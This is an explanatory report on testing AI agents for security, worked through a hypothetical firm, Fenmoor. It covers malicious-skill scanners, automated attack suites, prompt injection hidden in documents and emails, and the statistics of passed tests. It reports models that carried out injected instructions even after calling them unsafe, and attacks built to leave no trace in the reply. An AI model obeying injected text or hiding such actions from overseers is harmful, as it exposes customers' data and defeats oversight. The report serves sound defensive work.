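| Cisco | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| NVIDIA | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Tencent | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Tencent | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |

Tencent's scanner caught a far smaller share of malicious skills than the 99.7% it caught in Tencent's own test, which used a different model and different skills. The researchers also had to choose the score at which the scanner counts as blocking a skill, and a different cut-off would change its figures in both columns.

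The scanners' mistakes were often errors of judgement. Across three models, Tencent's scanner missed malicious skills 412 times, and in 324 of those cases it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. Many false alarms concerned passwords and keys. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key back to the service that issued it, which is how logging in normally works.

A more expensive model didn't reliably give better results. Tencent's scanner cost about 55 cents per skill with GPT-5.4 and less than one cent with Qwen3.6, but the two did about equally well overall. Adding a weak model can make a scanner worse. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), adding a small model to Cisco's scanner raised false alarms from 33 to 40 out of 60 safe skills and cut detections from 73 to 68 out of 80 malicious skills.

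These error rates matter more when malicious skills are rare. Yang, Ying and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include 16 malicious ones. Tencent's scanner with GPT-5.4 would catch about 14 of them but also flag about 850 safe skills, so only about one alarm in 60 would be correct. A website that hosts skills could not sensibly remove everything the scanner flagged, but Fenmoor has only one skill to check and could read it.

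### Automated attacks

A tester has to interact with an agent to learn how it behaves. Automated attack suites do this on a large scale. They include garak and PyRIT, which are free, and AI-Scan, a commercial product from the Chinese company NSFOCUS. A suite sends prompts from a library of known attacks, then uses a fixed rule or a second language model to determine from each reply whether the attack worked. Some suites also use a model to revise the next attempt based on the last reply.

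The suites differ in what they test. According to Yang and colleagues at Tencent, garak mainly tests models, while PyRIT also covers agents. AI-Infra-Guard's model tests draw on 16 collections with about 7,250 harmful requests. NSFOCUS advertises more than 100,000 test cases for its AI-Scan, and checks for hidden malicious behaviour in model files and known flaws in software such as Ollama. The company gives no figures for how often AI-Scan is right.

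A tester can check for prompt injection by hiding a harmless instruction in a document, such as a request to include a code word in the reply. If the code word appears, the agent has obeyed the document, and nobody has to interpret the answer. This doesn't prove the agent would reveal customers' addresses. Fenmoor could test whether it would on a copy of the system with invented customers.

Each message to a hosted agent costs money, so AI-Infra-Guard limits how many it sends. Once it confirms one type of problem, it stops testing for that type. If the agent seems to lack a capability, such as reading documents, the tool sends at most one mild test for attacks that depend on that capability. The tool's report can therefore show that an attack worked, but not how often such attacks work.

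### What a pass is worth

Suppose Fenmoor's agent resists every attack in a test. If each attack has the same probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen.

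| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The single mild test that AI-Infra-Guard may send shows almost nothing if the attack fails. Even after 100 failed attacks, the true success rate could be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A vulnerable model can easily pass a short test. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through text in emails, files and web pages. Every model was manipulated at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a 0.5% rate would pass a test of 100 such attacks about 61% of the time.

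Entrants could see the earlier conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, so they had an advantage over most real attackers. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in test libraries. If all 100,000 of NSFOCUS's test attacks failed, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.003%. But NSFOCUS counts only 21 types of attack. If all versions of a type succeed or fail together, the test has only 21 independent results and the limit is about 13%. Missed successes also raise the limit. If a judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, the limit after 100 apparent failures rises from 3% to about 3.75%.

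Above all, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker can study the agent and invent an attack that isn't in the library. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past it, even though earlier tests had recorded no successful attacks. A pass also applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test, so Fenmoor has to run the tests again if the provider changes the model.

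### Findings without a patch

Asset tools can store these results next to ordinary vulnerabilities. ServiceNow sorts AI findings into three types: vulnerability findings for known flaws in models, validation findings for the results of automated attacks, and posture findings for unsafe settings.

At Fenmoor, the database account with too much access would be a posture finding, and a successful injection through a delivery note would be a validation finding. A change to the hosted model fits none of the three types unless a new test reveals something harmful.

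No software update will fix either of Fenmoor's findings. The firm can close the posture finding by reducing the account's access and checking that the change worked. The validation finding is harder to close. Fenmoor could change the agent's instructions, add a filter or switch models, but it would then have to repeat the attack, and a few failed attempts would be weak evidence that the change had worked. The validation finding also wouldn't have an EPSS score or a KEV entry, though OWASP's score for AI agents could give it a severity.

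ServiceNow lets analysts postpone a validation finding if it is covered by a guardrail, a check that blocks or edits risky text while the system runs. A language model matches guardrails to findings, and the software can create rules that postpone similar findings in future. Postponing findings keeps the list short, but it can hide a risk, because a guardrail may exist without stopping the attack. Fenmoor should repeat the original attack with the guardrail switched on before postponing a finding, and reopen it whenever the model or the guardrail changes.

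### Limiting the damage

Fenmoor can't prevent every injection, but it can limit what a successful one achieves. David C recommends assuming that an attacker who controls the text a model is reading can also control every tool the model can use. The model's access should therefore drop to that of whoever wrote the text.

For Fenmoor, this would mean that the agent could look up only the bookings of the customer it is answering. The MCP server would have to take the customer's identity from the login, because an injection could make the model request someone else's records. A malicious message could still fool the agent, but it would expose only data the sender was already entitled to see. Delivery notes are harder, since a haulier may have written the text that the agent reads while answering a customer. The agent should then have access only to data that both the haulier and the customer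 are allowed to see. These limits would make the agent less useful, because it could no longer compare several customers' bookings while reading outsiders' documents.

David C's advice rests on reasoning rather than measurements, but an experiment by Mecca and colleagues suggests why firm limits are better than written warnings. They tested five popular skills with weaknesses on six models each, using attacks that could do no real harm. The attacks worked in 13 of 30 runs, and some models carried out the attack even after describing it as unsafe. After the researchers patched the skills, three attacks still worked. In one, the model did not follow a new instruction to warn the user and wait for approval. In the other two, the warning was in a troubleshooting section that the models never read. These patches depended on the model reading and following a written instruction, whereas a database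 blocks a forbidden request whatever the model does.

The experiment was small and didn't test database permissions directly. For three of the patched skills, none of the six attack runs succeeded, but every attack on one of the three had also failed before the patch. Six failed attacks are also compatible with a success rate of up to 39%.

Checks on the text are less dependable. NSFOCUS sells a filter that combines a list of more than 300,000 sensitive words with a language model. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. Fenmoor would do better to check the agent's actions before it takes them. A small program between the agent and the MCP server could reject a lookup for a second customer in the same conversation, or hold a change to a booking until an employee approves it.

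The firm should also keep a record of the agent's tool calls. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply met certain conditions, including showing no sign of the attack. Someone at Fenmoor who read only the replies could miss such an attack, but a log of lookups would show that the agent had opened the wrong customer's record. These controls would keep working even if the provider suddenly replaced the hosted model, because none of them depends on how the model behaves.
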